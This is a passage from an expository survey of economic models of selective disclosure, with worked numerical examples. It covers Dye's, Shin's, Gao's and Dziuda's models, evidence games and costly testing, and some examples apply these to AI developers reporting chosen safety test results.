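Receivers' guesses about hidden numbers hardly changed over the 50 rounds. But subjects never learned how a round had turned out, and Farina and Leccese chose this design partly because unraveling is most likely to keep failing under it. The estimates of beliefs about partial disclosure are also less certain than the disclosure rates, since they come from only 200 cases.

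The second heading therefore led senders to disclose more bad news because they overestimated how skeptical receivers would be. They disclosed more low numbers than was good for them, since a sender who hid a 2 could expect a guess of about 2.6. If they had learned this, they would have had a reason to hide their 2s again. A report with fixed headings may likewise lead developers to disclose more if they believe that readers notice blanks, but this benefit could fade if they learn that readers don't.

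### Choosing the attribute to suit the receiver

The senders in that experiment had room for both numbers. When there is room for only one, every message omits something, and the receiver has to consider why the sender chose the attribute it showed. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) studies this problem when receivers want different things. In one example, a ski resort advertises family activities to parents and parties to young snowboarders, and both advertisements can be true even though each omits what the other shows.

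In their model, an offer has two attributes, and its value to a receiver is the sum of what each is worth to her. The sender can show her only one. A sender that has collected data about her shows the attribute she will like more, and a sender without data picks one without regard to her tastes. She accepts if the offer's expected value is higher than that of her best alternative.

Suppose a receiver is choosing between an option with two attributes, of which the sender shows her one, and an alternative worth 1. Each attribute is worth between 0 and 1 to her, with all values equally likely. If the sender picks the attribute at random, she estimates the hidden one at 0.5, and her choice is worth 1.125 on average. If she knows the sender picked the better one, she estimates the hidden one at half the value of the one she sees, since it must be worth less. Her average rises to 1.148, compared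 with 1.167 if she could see both. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that, at fixed prices, a receiver who knows about the selection gains from it for a broad class of distributions, including the normal and the exponential. She can lose if very low values are common enough. Her gain also depends on knowing that there were exactly two attributes, so this is a model of omissions the receiver can see.

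The sender may not gain from selecting. If the receiver's alternative is worth only 0.6, she accepts 90% of the time when the sender chooses at random but 84% of the time when she knows that it selects. The sender would do better if she believed a promise not to collect data, but she can't check whether it keeps that promise. If she did believe it, the sender could raise her acceptance rate to 99% by secretly collecting the data. The sender therefore collects the data, and because the receiver expects this, she accepts 84% of the time.

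A law that requires the receiver's consent to data collection lets a sender credibly promise to choose at random what to disclose, because she can see whether the sender is collecting data. When competition is weak, senders may use the law to make this commitment, which leaves wary receivers with less information. With enough similar competitors, each receiver is likely to have a good alternative, and senders prefer to select what they disclose even when she can see them doing it.

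Hoffmann and colleagues also consider unwary receivers, who assume the attribute they see was chosen at random. With a single sender and values spread symmetrically around one peak, selection again helps an unwary receiver who was leaning toward rejection and harms one who was leaning toward acceptance. If all the available offers come from similar competing senders, she overestimates every offer but still chooses the one with the best disclosed attribute, as a wary receiver would. Competition protects her less if the senders differ or if only some of them select what to disclose.

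Both wary and unwary customers can lose when a firm sets each customer's price by how much she seems to value the product. If there is only one seller, it can charge a wary customer the full amount by which she values the product over her alternative, so she neither gains nor loses from selection. An unwary customer pays for value the product doesn't have and would do better not to buy.

When two similar firms compete, the customer buys from the one she prefers and pays the difference between her valuations of the two. Selection makes the firms look more different to a wary customer, which raises the price. If the firms' best attributes are worth 0.9 and 0.6 to her, she values the offers at 1.35 and 0.90 and pays 0.45. An unwary customer values them at 1.4 and 1.1 and pays 0.30. Averaged over all values in this example, a wary customer is left with 0.80 after paying, compared with 0.83 if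 both firms picked at random which attribute to show. An unwary customer is left with 0.93. When many firms compete, the winner usually has a close rival and can't charge much, so wary customers gain from selection again.

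## When the receiver does not know how many results exist

A heater may lack a fire-safety rating simply because its maker never had it tested. Buyers' doubt about whether it was tested is enough to stop unraveling, even when there is only one fact to disclose.

### One fact the sender may not have

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Competitors learn nothing useful from such a fact, so fear of helping them can't explain why managers withhold it. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether the manager has the fact. The manager can prove the fact if he has it, but he can't prove that he doesn't have it.

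Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the sender know it with probability *q*. The buyer pays the quality she expects, and *h* is the price she pays a silent sender. An informed sender discloses any quality above *h* and hides anything below it. The silent senders are therefore the uninformed, who make up a share 1 − *q* of all senders and have an average quality of 1/2, and those hiding a quality below *h*, who make up a share *qh* and have an average quality of *h*/2. The price of silence has to equal the average over both groups:

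*h* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qh*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qh*], which gives *h* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

If the sender is informed with probability 0.5, he discloses only qualities above *h* = 0.41. If he is informed with probability 0.9, *h* falls to 0.24.

The price paid to silent senders stays above zero, unlike in the original unraveling argument, because uninformed senders have to stay silent and their average quality is 0.5. When *q* is 0.9, about two-thirds of silent senders are hiding something. The buyer knows this and still pays 0.24, because the other third are uninformed. Even when *q* is 0.99, the buyer pays silent senders 0.09, and 9% of informed senders withhold what they know.

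The uninformed senders lose, because their products are worth 0.5 on average but they receive 0.41 or 0.24. The difference goes to senders who are hiding something worse.

Jung and Kwon (1988) pointed out in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* that outside news can expose a sender who has been withholding. Suppose *q* is 0.5, the sender has stayed silent, and investors then learn from another source that quality is below 0.5. The price investors set when the sender is silent drops from 0.41 to 0.21. A sender with quality 0.3 now has a reason to disclose it, which he didn't have before. His disclosure shows that quality is higher than investors expected after the news. Unless he has only just learned the quality, it also shows that he was withholding it.

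### Many projects and only the successes shown

Dye's manager has at most one fact to disclose. In *News Management and the Value of Firms* (1994), Shin studied how a firm is priced when its managers manage the release of news but don't lie. He later developed a model with many separate outcomes in *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003) and restated it in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (2006).

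A firm has *n* projects, and each succeeds with probability *p*. By the time of the report, the manager has learned each outcome with probability *q*, independently of the others. Investors know *n*, *p* and *q*, but they don't know how many outcomes he has learned.

Full, honest reporting can't be an equilibrium here. Suppose there are ten projects, *p* is 0.5, and the manager knows of four successes and three failures. If investors took every report as complete, a full report would lead them to expect 5.5 successes, the four he reported plus half of the three undecided projects. If he left out the failures, six projects would look undecided and investors' estimate would rise to 7.

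In the equilibrium that Shin concentrates on, the manager shows every success he knows of and no failures. An unreported project has then either succeeded without the manager learning of it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or failed, which has probability 1 − *p*. The chance that it succeeded is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

With ten projects and *p* = 0.5, the same report of four successes has quite different meanings:

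| Chance *q* that the manager learns an outcome | Chance that an unreported project succeeded | Average number of successes reported | Expected total after a report of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |

When *q* is 1, investors assume that every unreported project failed, as in the unraveling argument. When *q* is lower, they discount the report without assuming the worst. A given number of successes is weaker evidence when it comes from a better-informed manager, because he has had more opportunity to omit failures.

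This equilibrium also depends on how investors would react if a manager did show a failure. Shin assumes they would infer that the manager knows every outcome and that every project he hadn't shown to be a success had failed. Shin notes that other equilibria exist. If investors treat a certain report as a bad sign, managers will avoid sending it if they can, so only those with no alternative will send it, which confirms the investors' view.

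The problem is harder when investors don't know *q* either. A manager who knows little would like investors to realize this, and Shin suggests that he might hold back some successes to look poorly informed. Shin left open whether showing every success can stop being an equilibrium, but the ten projects provide an example in which it does. Let *q* be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and suppose investors believe that managers show all their successes. A report of one success most likely comes from a manager who knows little, so investors expect 4.8 successes in total. A report of three most likely comes from a manager who knows a lot, so they expect only 4.6. A manager with three successes would therefore do better to show one. But Shin found that showing every success remains an equilibrium if the possible values of *q* are close enough together.

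### One pass from an unknown number of tests

Investors in Shin's model at least know how many projects there are. A reader of safety tests often doesn't know even that. Suppose a developer ran the easy test, which a safe system passes with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.4, either once or ten times. The two are equally likely, only the developer knows which happened, and it can show one result (*K* = 1). The chances that it has a pass to show are

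½(0.8) + ½(1 − 0.2¹⁰) = 0.90 if the system is safe, and

½(0.4) + ½(1 − 0.6¹⁰) = 0.70 if it is unsafe.

If half of all systems are safe, a pass raises the receiver's belief in safety to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.70), or 0.56. If she had known *N*, her belief would have been 0.67 for a developer that ran one test and 0.50 for a developer that ran ten. Because she suspects selection but can't be sure of it, she trusts the pass too little if the developer ran one test and too much if it selected the pass from ten. Her figure of 0.56 is correct on average, since about 38% of the passes she sees come from developers that ran only one test.

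Averaging over passes and failures gives the belief each kind of developer can expect:

| Developer | Average belief in safety if the receiver knows *N* | Average belief if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe system, one test | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe system, one test | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Safe system, ten tests | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Unsafe system, ten tests | 0.50 | 0.56 |

When the receiver doesn't know *N*, it rates an unsafe system tested ten times as more likely to be safe, on average, than a safe system tested once. The developer with one test is in the same position as Dye's uninformed sender, because it has less to hide than the receiver suspects and can't prove it.

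The receiver also loses some of the revelation effect. If she sees no pass, she puts the chance of safety at 0.25, because nearly every developer without a pass ran one test and failed it. She therefore gives the same 0.25 chance to the rare developer that failed all ten tests, whereas a receiver who knew *N* would be almost certain that its system was unsafe.

### Whether a promised rule would do better

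The receiver in these models waits for the evidence and then does what seems best. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, found conditions under which she gains nothing by committing in advance to a rule for rewarding evidence, such as a promise to treat silence harshly or to reward candor.

In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as he can get. Half of professors have no evidence about their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection, and are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence stay silent, as do those with no evidence, so the dean pays every silent professor 50, the average worth of the two groups combined.

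Professors with bad evidence will show it only if the dean promises them at least as much as she pays professors who show nothing. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with no evidence, so the closest she can come to paying each group what it is worth is to pay both 50, which she already does without a promise.

Her error, measured as the average squared gap between salary and worth, is 150. If she promised to pay silent professors only 30, as the unraveling argument might suggest, those with bad evidence would gain nothing by hiding it. But those with no evidence would also get 30, and her error would rise to 450. If a rule forbade her to hold silence against anyone, she would pay silent professors 60, and her error would be 225.

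Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to remain silent. Courts in the United States interpret the right to bar judges and juries from inferring guilt from a defendant's refusal to answer, while a 1994 English law allows some such inferences. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should allow these inferences. Their argument concerns only the accuracy of verdicts, and a legal system may have other reasons for the right, such as discouraging coercive questioning.

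### Breaking ties in favor of the truth

The general result needs a way to choose among equilibria. In a second version of the example, 20% of professors have only good evidence and are worth 102, while 5% have both good and bad evidence and are worth 42. One equilibrium resembles the first example: both groups show only the good evidence and get 90. In another, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. If a professor did show good evidence, the dean would assume he was probably also hiding a rejection, so no professor has a reason to show it.

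Hart and colleagues exclude the second equilibrium with two conditions, which they call truth-leaning. A sender shows everything if that earns him as much as any other message. If the receiver gets a message that nobody was expected to send, she assumes it contains all the sender's evidence. Unexpected good evidence would then earn 102, so the silent equilibrium no longer holds. Both conditions follow from giving senders a tiny bonus for telling the whole truth and a tiny probability of telling it regardless.

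Their theorem is that each sender gets the same reward in the truth-leaning equilibrium as under the best rule the receiver could commit to. It requires every sender to want a higher reward, whatever his evidence. For any belief the receiver might hold, there must be one best reward, and her payoff must keep falling as the reward moves away from it in either direction. The sender must also be able to show everything he has. If he can pass for a second sender by hiding evidence, he must also be able to pass for anyone the second sender could pass for.

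Under these conditions, a sender imitates only people the receiver values more highly than him. To separate the two, she would have to pay the imitator more, when she wants to pay him less. Hart and colleagues also show that the equilibria in Dye's and Shin's models give the same rewards as truth-leaning ones. So a buyer who wants to pay an accurate price can't do better by announcing in advance a price for silence other than the 0.41 she pays in Dye's model.

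Commitment can help when one of the conditions fails. Suppose half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, while the other half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Without a promise, nobody shows anything and everyone gets 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, professors with bad evidence will show it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. She then pays them what they are worth and overpays only the others. The promise has to be binding, because once the professors with bad evidence have shown it, she would rather pay the silent ones 60.

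The requirement that senders be able to show everything matters more for selection, because it fails whenever *N* is larger than *K*. Hart and colleagues give an example with three equally common senders, worth 0, 2 and 4, in which the most valuable can't show his own evidence and has to imitate one of the other two. If he imitates the sender worth 2, both get 3 and the least valuable gets 0. If he imitates the sender worth 0, all three get 2. Both outcomes are equilibria that meet the truth-leaning conditions, but the first is better for the receiver, and if she can commit to rewards in advance, she will choose ones that produce it.

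When a developer ran either one test or ten and could show only one result, the theorem doesn't apply, but a direct calculation shows that the receiver still wouldn't gain by promising different rewards. To persuade a developer with both passes and failures to show a failure, she would have to respond to a failure at least as favorably as to a pass. Developers with only failures would then get that same response. The best rule of this kind treats a pass and a failure alike, which gives her no information.

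### Yes-or-no decisions and competing equilibria

A dean can adjust a salary by small amounts, but a regulator may only be able to approve or reject. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, showed that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the receiver's choice is limited in this way. In the example, an aircraft maker asks the US aviation regulator to certify a design that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the maker has evidence of this, such as failures in test flights, with probability 2/3. In all other cases, it has no evidence. The regulator approves only if it puts the chance of a good design at 2/3 or more.

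If makers hide all their bad evidence, the chance of a good design stays at 1/2 after silence, and the regulator rejects. A maker with bad evidence then gains nothing by hiding it, so the truth-leaning conditions require the maker to disclose it. But if all such makers disclosed, the chance of a good design after silence would be 3/4 and the regulator would approve, so they would hide their evidence again.

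Jiang solves this by adding a little uncertainty about the regulator's preferences. Silence then always has a small chance of winning approval, so makers with bad evidence strictly prefer to hide it. An equilibrium always remains as this uncertainty shrinks to zero, and Jiang calls it purifiable. A tiny bonus for honesty leads to a different equilibrium, in which a quarter of the makers with bad evidence hide it and the chance of a good design after silence is exactly 2/3. The regulator rejects the design in both equilibria, so this example casts more doubt on the method of choosing an equilibrium than on the predicted decision.

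Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, offered another way to choose among equilibria, a test based on what groups of senders could do together. Suppose a group announces that its members will switch to certain messages. If only those senders are able and willing to join, and all of them gain when the receiver believes the announcement, the original equilibrium fails the test. They prove that under the conditions Hart and colleagues assume, every truth-leaning equilibrium passes. The truth-leaning outcome is also the only one that passes, leaving aside cases where two different groups happen to have exactly the same value. This strengthens the case for the truth-leaning prediction, because the test does not require senders to prefer honesty.

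Outside those conditions, the equilibrium that is best for the receiver can depend on an implausible interpretation of silence. In one of their examples, a centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country, and can prove it or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from electing the suitable challenger, 0 from electing the other and 0.9 from re-electing the incumbent. She would re-elect a silent incumbent if she had no idea which challenger was suitable. But if she treats silence as near-proof that, say, the left-wing challenger is suitable, she elects that challenger instead, and there is an equilibrium in which she always learns the truth. This interpretation is hard to justify because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is suitable. Only the equilibrium in which he always stays silent and wins passes the test.

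Sometimes no equilibrium passes the test. In a second example, the first sender can use either of two messages, the second can use only one of them, and the third can use only the other. In the only equilibrium, the first and third senders use the same message and each gets 0.4. The first and second senders could each get 0.5 by sharing the other message. But the third sender would then be the only one using his message and would get 0.9, so the first sender would want to switch back to it.

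### When the sender can change the evidence

The commitment theorem assumes that the possible evidence and how common each kind is are fixed. It compares rules for rewarding evidence and doesn't cover rules that change what the receiver can see. If the receiver could see *N* in the example of one test or ten, informativeness would rise from 0.25 to 0.29 and an honest single pass would again be worth 0.67. No rule for rewarding the displayed result could achieve this, because a pass from one test looks the same as a pass from ten.

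The theorem also leaves out what senders do before they have any evidence, including how they choose *N*. Suppose a sender secretly chooses between a safe project, whose quality is always 0.5, and a risky one, whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 and so averages 0.45. There is a one-half probability that he can later prove the quality of the project he chose. The receiver pays him an amount equal to the quality she expects.

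If the receiver expects the safe project, she pays 0.5 for silence. A sender who chose the risky project could then disclose any quality above 0.5, hide anything lower, and earn 0.54 on average, so she can't keep expecting the safe project. If she expects the risky one, she pays 0.37 for silence. The sender then earns 0.45 from the risky project and 0.44 from the safe one, so he chooses the risky project, even though it is worse, because he can hide its bad outcomes.

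Here the receiver could change the sender's choice by promising to pay slightly less than 0.3 for silence. Hiding bad outcomes would then gain him too little to make up for the risky project's lower average, so he would choose the safe one. But she would then know that every silent sender had a project worth 0.5 and would be tempted to pay that much, so the promise works only if she can't go back on it. It also means underpaying every sender who has no proof, so she would make it only if she cared enough about the project's quality as well as about paying the right price.

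## Why a selective sender also shows some unfavorable evidence

The managers in Shin's model show every success and no failures, but real advocates often concede some unfavorable evidence. An advertisement for dBase IV, for example, told customers that the software cost more than competing products and handled errors less well. *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) explains why a biased sender might volunteer such evidence. The example comes from a 2006 version of the paper, which sets out the full model.

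### Conceding a point to look honest

In one of Dziuda's examples, a financial adviser knows all the arguments for and against an investment. He can prove each argument but can't prove that he has shown them all, and the investor doesn't know how many there are. An honest adviser reveals everything, while a biased one wants the investor to invest regardless of the arguments. She cares about the share of arguments in favor, and the adviser doesn't know how large a share would persuade her.

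Suppose half of advisers are biased, and the number of arguments against the investment is anywhere from 0 to 20, all equally likely. (Dziuda treats this number as continuous, so an adviser can hold a fraction of an argument.) Consider advisers with 10 arguments in favor. If the biased ones showed only those 10, the investor could identify them, because an honest adviser almost always has an argument against. She would then fall back on the average share of favorable arguments for investments with 10 in favor, which is 0.55. A report with 10 arguments for and 1 against would come only from honest advisers, so she would believe it and put the share at 0.91. Biased advisers would therefore do better to add an argument against.

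As more of them do this, the concession loses its value. In equilibrium, biased advisers spread their reports over a range of concessions, from none up to a limit λ, and every report in the range earns the same estimate. The limit solves

10 / (10 + λ) = the average share in favor among all advisers whose reports fall in the range.

These are all the biased advisers, plus the honest ones with at most λ arguments against. In this example, λ is 6.6 and the investor's estimate is 0.60. Biased advisers with more than 6.6 arguments against hide some of them, and the advisers with the most to hide disclose the fewest arguments against.

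The arguments against the investment therefore don't affect her decision. A shorter list of them means a better investment if the adviser is honest, but more hidden arguments if he is biased, and Dziuda shows that these two effects cancel exactly. The arguments in favor do affect her decision, because honest and biased advisers both reveal all of them. Her estimate is 0.46 after 5 arguments in favor and 0.74 after 20, as long as the adviser reveals no more arguments against than the limit for that number of arguments in favor.

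Suppose the investor invests only if she thinks the share of favorable arguments is at least 0.7. An honest adviser with 10 arguments for and 2 against can't persuade her, even though the true share is 0.83, high enough that both of them would want her to invest. But a biased adviser with 20 for and 20 against can persuade her by hiding most of the 20 against.

An adviser can prove he is honest only by making a weaker case. A report with more than 6.6 arguments against proves his honesty, because no biased adviser would send it. If he reports 10 for and 8 against, for example, the person he advises believes him but puts the share at 0.56, lower than the 0.60 she would have reached if he had hidden a few of the arguments against.

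Biased advisers are more one-sided when the investor trusts advisers more. If only a tenth of advisers are biased, the limit on concessions falls from 6.6 to 3.6 and the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.74. If the investor doesn't know which way an adviser might be biased, she ignores short reports because she can't tell which kind of argument he would have hidden.

The model has many equilibria, but biased senders show some unfavorable evidence in all of them. The equilibrium described here is the most informative, and it is the only one that remains if hiding evidence has a small fixed cost. The model's main weakness is its assumption that a known share of senders reveal everything. Dziuda shows that the result still holds if most of these senders are strategic but want the receiver to choose well, as long as a few reveal everything.

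### Trimming a large dataset

Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, found that selective senders may also show unfavorable results even when no sender is honest by nature. The sender holds a large dataset and can drop any observations before submitting it. The receiver knows how common datasets of each size are, but not the size of the sender's. Gao assumes the dataset is so large that chance variation averages out and the proportions in the complete dataset match the state exactly. Large finite datasets lead to nearly the same outcome.

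Suppose 70% of results are good in the better state and 50% in the worse one. A sender in the worse state has 100 results, 50 of them good. It submits all 50 good results but only 21 of the bad ones, so that good results make up about 70% of the total. A sender in the better state with 71 results would have the same dataset, so the receiver can't detect the omission from the proportions. Gao calls this an imitation strategy.

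Dropping more bad results wouldn't help. A dataset with 90% good results would fit neither state, so the receiver would know it was incomplete.

Trimming makes the dataset smaller, and the receiver can see its size. To imitate a given dataset from the better state, a sender in the worse state must start with *r* times as much data, where

*r* = the largest value, over all outcomes, of (frequency in the better state) / (frequency in the worse state).

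Here *r*, which Gao calls the distinguishability factor, is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Because *r* is greater than 1, a larger set of disclosed results is stronger evidence for the better state, since fewer senders in the worse state can imitate it.

For example, let the two states be equally likely, and let complete datasets range from 0 to 100 results. Sizes near 50 are the most common, and frequency falls in a straight line to zero at both ends. Every sender submits the largest dataset it can with 70% good results:

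| Results submitted | Results a sender in the worse state needs | Receiver's belief in the better state |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 56 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 70 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 84 | 0.64 |
| 70 | 98 | 0.91 |
| More than 71 | More than 100 | 1 |

All these datasets have the same proportions, so a receiver who looked only at the percentage of good results would treat them alike.

Senders in the better state lose unless they have more than 71 results. One with 30 results submits all of them, but the receiver puts only a 0.34 probability on the better state. Senders in the worse state gain, and those with the most data gain the most. When one of them has 98 results, half of them bad, the receiver puts a 0.91 probability on the better state. If the receiver expects senders to hold more data, no sender gains and many lose, because any dataset is more likely to be a trimmed version of a larger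 one. If the receiver knew exactly how many results each sender held, she would notice any trimming and learn the state.

### Which results are hard to imitate

Gao's main example is an algorithm that forecasts rain. A 2024 version of Gao's paper gives the frequency of each outcome for algorithms of three qualities:

| Outcome | Best | Middling | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast of no rain | 60% | 40% | 40% |
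| Correct forecast of rain | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| False alarm | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Missed rain | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose first that the algorithm can only be the best or the worst. False alarms are three times as common with the worst and would be the most informative outcome in a complete record, but they don't help the receiver here because the sender can delete them. The sender can't invent correct forecasts of no rain, so the number it has limits what it can show. These are only 1.5 times as common with the best algorithm, so a sender with 100 forecasts from the worst can imitate one with 67 from the best.

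*r* is 2 on the easy safety test from earlier sections and 5 on the hard one. To imitate a large set of results from a safe system, the developer of an unsafe system would therefore need twice as many results on the easy test and five times as many on the hard one.

The receiver can make imitation harder by asking for more detail. In the example with 70% and 50% good results, suppose good results from difficult cases make up 40% of all results in the better state and 10% in the worse one. If the sender has to report them separately, *r* rises from 1.4 to 4. A sender with 100 results in the worse state has only 10 good results from difficult cases, enough to imitate a dataset of 25 instead of 71. Gao proves that dividing outcomes more finely never makes the receiver worse off, but it helps only if a new category raises the factor for some pair of states.

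### Why the sender keeps any bad results

With only two states, the bad results that the sender includes don't change the receiver's belief. In the example of 71 results, the receiver would learn just as much from the 50 good ones alone. Gao points out that an equilibrium in which senders submit only the good results, as in Shin's model, has the same outcome.

The dataset includes both favorable and unfavorable results because of the truth-leaning conditions, under which senders show everything when doing so doesn't hurt them. Senders in the better state therefore submit complete datasets, including the bad results, and the others copy them. Gieczewski and Titova's test supports the prediction about the receiver's beliefs more than the prediction about which bad results she sees.

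With three states, the sender can have a stronger reason to keep unfavorable results. An owner of the worst forecasting algorithm who imitates the best one keeps 67 of 100 forecasts, including about 7 that missed rain. The middling algorithm misses rain so seldom that its owner would need 133 forecasts to have that many misses. If the owner of the worst algorithm deleted some of these misses, owners of the middling algorithm with slightly fewer than 133 forecasts could submit the same record, so the receiver would think less of it.

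A better algorithm can even leave its owner worse off. With 100 forecasts each, the owner of the worst algorithm can imitate 67 forecasts from the best, while the owner of the middling one can imitate only 50. Gao finds that the owner of the worst algorithm can then get the more favorable response. The owner of a middling algorithm may do best by being honest when they have a moderate amount of data. If they have little, the receiver suspects them of imitation, and if they have a lot, they are tempted to imitate the best algorithm.

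*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) describes a setting in which senders hide even mildly favorable results. Each generation receives a record from the one before, adds one result, and chooses what to pass on to make the next generation as optimistic as possible. Sometimes the record gets lost and the next generation has to start again.

Suppose an excellent result has a probability of 0.2 in the good state and 0.05 in the bad one, a fair result 0.4 and 0.3, and a poor result 0.4 and 0.65. A fair result is mildly good news by itself. But each result shown also implies another stretch of time in which earlier generations may have dropped poor results. If records rarely get lost, these stretches are long and the bad implication outweighs the good news. With these numbers, generations can pass on both excellent and fair results in equilibrium only if the record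 gets through at most 71% of the time. When it almost always gets through, they pass on only excellent results.

Antić and Pei reach this conclusion by requiring either that better results make the receiver more optimistic or that senders show everything above some cutoff. They show that these requirements conflict with the truth-leaning conditions Gao uses when records almost always get through and at least two grades are favorable. Theory therefore doesn't settle how much unfavorable evidence a selective sender will show.

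### Choosing where the record begins

Sometimes the sender can't drop individual results but can choose the period that a report covers. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2022) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with internal money before it opens to outside investors. Investors don't know when this trading began. The manager can start the disclosed record at any date but has to show every return from then until the present.

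In the model, each week's return is high or low. High returns are more common if the fund's strategy is good, and low returns are more common by the same amount if it is bad. If the returns are taken at face value, only the number of high returns minus the number of low ones matters. The manager therefore seems to do best by starting at the date that makes this difference, *M*, as large as possible.

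Suppose half of all strategies are good, each return correctly indicates the strategy's quality with probability 2/3, and the trial lasts nine weeks on average. A record of three high returns has a face value of 0.89, which is the probability that the strategy is good if the record is complete. In equilibrium, investors assign a probability of only 0.74, because the manager may have left earlier losses out of the record.

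If the manager shows a low return followed by three high ones, investors' belief is also 0.74. They ignore the early loss, which the manager could have left out. To see why a manager would show it, suppose every manager started the record at the most flattering date. Managers who cut off many losses would all show the same short records, and investors would become very suspicious of those records. A manager whose history began with just one loss would then do better to show all of it and be taken at face value. In equilibrium, some managers with worse histories copy these longer records too, until showing one earns a manager no more than showing a short record. A record with two losses before the three high returns has a face value of only 0.67, so the manager cuts at least one of the losses.

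If the three high returns come first and the low one last, however, the manager can't remove the loss without dropping the entire record. Investors' belief is then 0.59 instead of 0.74, even though the four returns are the same. A sender who could drop any result would have removed the loss in both cases.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) describes a 2023 model by Lou in which a sender who discloses one experiment must also disclose all the earlier ones, but can choose where to stop. The sender cannot omit early failures when disclosing later results, and the receiver has to consider that the sender may have withheld results after the last one disclosed.

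### Which signs of candor survive

The three models give different reasons for showing unfavorable evidence, and the receiver needs different background knowledge in each:

| Model | Why unfavorable evidence appears | What the receiver must know |
|---|---|---|
| Dziuda | Biased senders want to resemble honest ones | How common honest senders are, and how many arguments on each side are likely |
| Gao | Senders copy the complete dataset of a better state | How often each outcome occurs in each state, and how large datasets tend to be |
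| Jiang | Short, flattering records attract too much suspicion | How accurate each result is, how long records tend to be, and that the record has no gaps |

None of them requires the receiver to know *N*, but she must know how likely different values are. In Dziuda's model, she does better when she is less uncertain about the number of arguments. When she strongly suspects bias, she may even prefer an adviser who has seen fewer arguments, because she can better estimate how many he is hiding. For the same reason, Dziuda suggests that a newspaper with few reporters may be less able to mislead its readers than one with many.

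Unfavorable results are a weak sign that a sender is candid, including those in AI developers' release documents. A realistic mix of good and bad results is no better, since Gao's senders trim their data to produce one. An early setback followed by success is also a weak sign if the sender chose where the account begins.

An unfavorable result is more informative if the sender could not have left it out, as with the hedge fund's latest loss. A sender can also prove its candor with a report so unfavorable that no biased sender would have chosen it, but few senders will want to do this.

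The number of favorable results is a better sign because a sender can delete failures but can't create successes. It is especially informative when the worse state rarely produces results of that kind. How informative a given number is still depends on how many results the sender could have collected. If the hedge fund's trial lasts 99 weeks on average instead of nine, investors' belief after three high returns falls from 0.74 to 0.31.

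## When the sender decides how many tests to run

So far, the sender has had no control over the number of results, *N*, and the receiver has known either *N* or how common each value of *N* was. But developers choose how many tests to run, and they can take the receiver's reaction into account. A receiver who understands what tests cost and what the sender stands to gain may then be able to work out *N* without seeing it.

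### Testing to avoid suspicion

Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009) models a biased sender who decides in advance how much costly research to do and then chooses which results to report. The receiver can't see how much he did, but she can work out how much would be worthwhile for him, and she treats any result missing from that total as unfavorable. A sender who did less would therefore look as if he were hiding results. In equilibrium, he does more research than he would if she could observe the amount, discloses all of it, and is strictly worse off.

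In this example, a developer doesn't yet know whether its system is safe, and it can run the easy test once or not at all. As before, half of all systems are safe, and a safe system passes with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.4. The developer's payoff is the probability the receiver assigns to the system being safe, minus 0.05 if the developer runs the test.

If the receiver can see whether the developer tests, the developer won't test. A pass would raise her belief to 0.67 and a failure would lower it to 0.25. Her expected belief would still be 0.50, the same as without a test, so the developer would pay 0.05 for no expected gain.

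If she can't see whether the developer has tested, she can't go on believing that it doesn't test. If she did, it could test secretly, show a pass and hide a failure, which would give it an average belief of 0.60 and a payoff of 0.55. She therefore expects a test and reads silence as a failure. A developer that hasn't tested gets only 0.25, so the developer tests and gets 0.45 on average.

The developer loses 0.05 and the receiver learns something she otherwise wouldn't have. Henry concludes that such extra research can benefit society, so a law requiring senders to disclose all their results can do harm. If every developer in the example obeyed such a law, silence would mean that a developer hadn't tested. The receiver's belief after silence would return to 0.50, and developers would stop testing. The law is more attractive in other cases Henry identifies, where the sender does withhold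 evidence.

Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, study a sender who pays for each result and shows only the highest. They find that his total spending stays significant even when each result costs very little, because he collects more of them. It would be small if the receiver could see how many he collected. In either case, her belief averaged over the possible outcomes must equal her initial belief, so the spending is wasted from his point of view, although it gives her information.

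Their findings are less clear-cut when the sender already knows the state. A sender in the bad state may then collect more results than one in the good state, to match the other's best result. Matching is easier when very high results are only slightly more common in the good state, and it makes the displayed result less informative.

### Stopping at the first success

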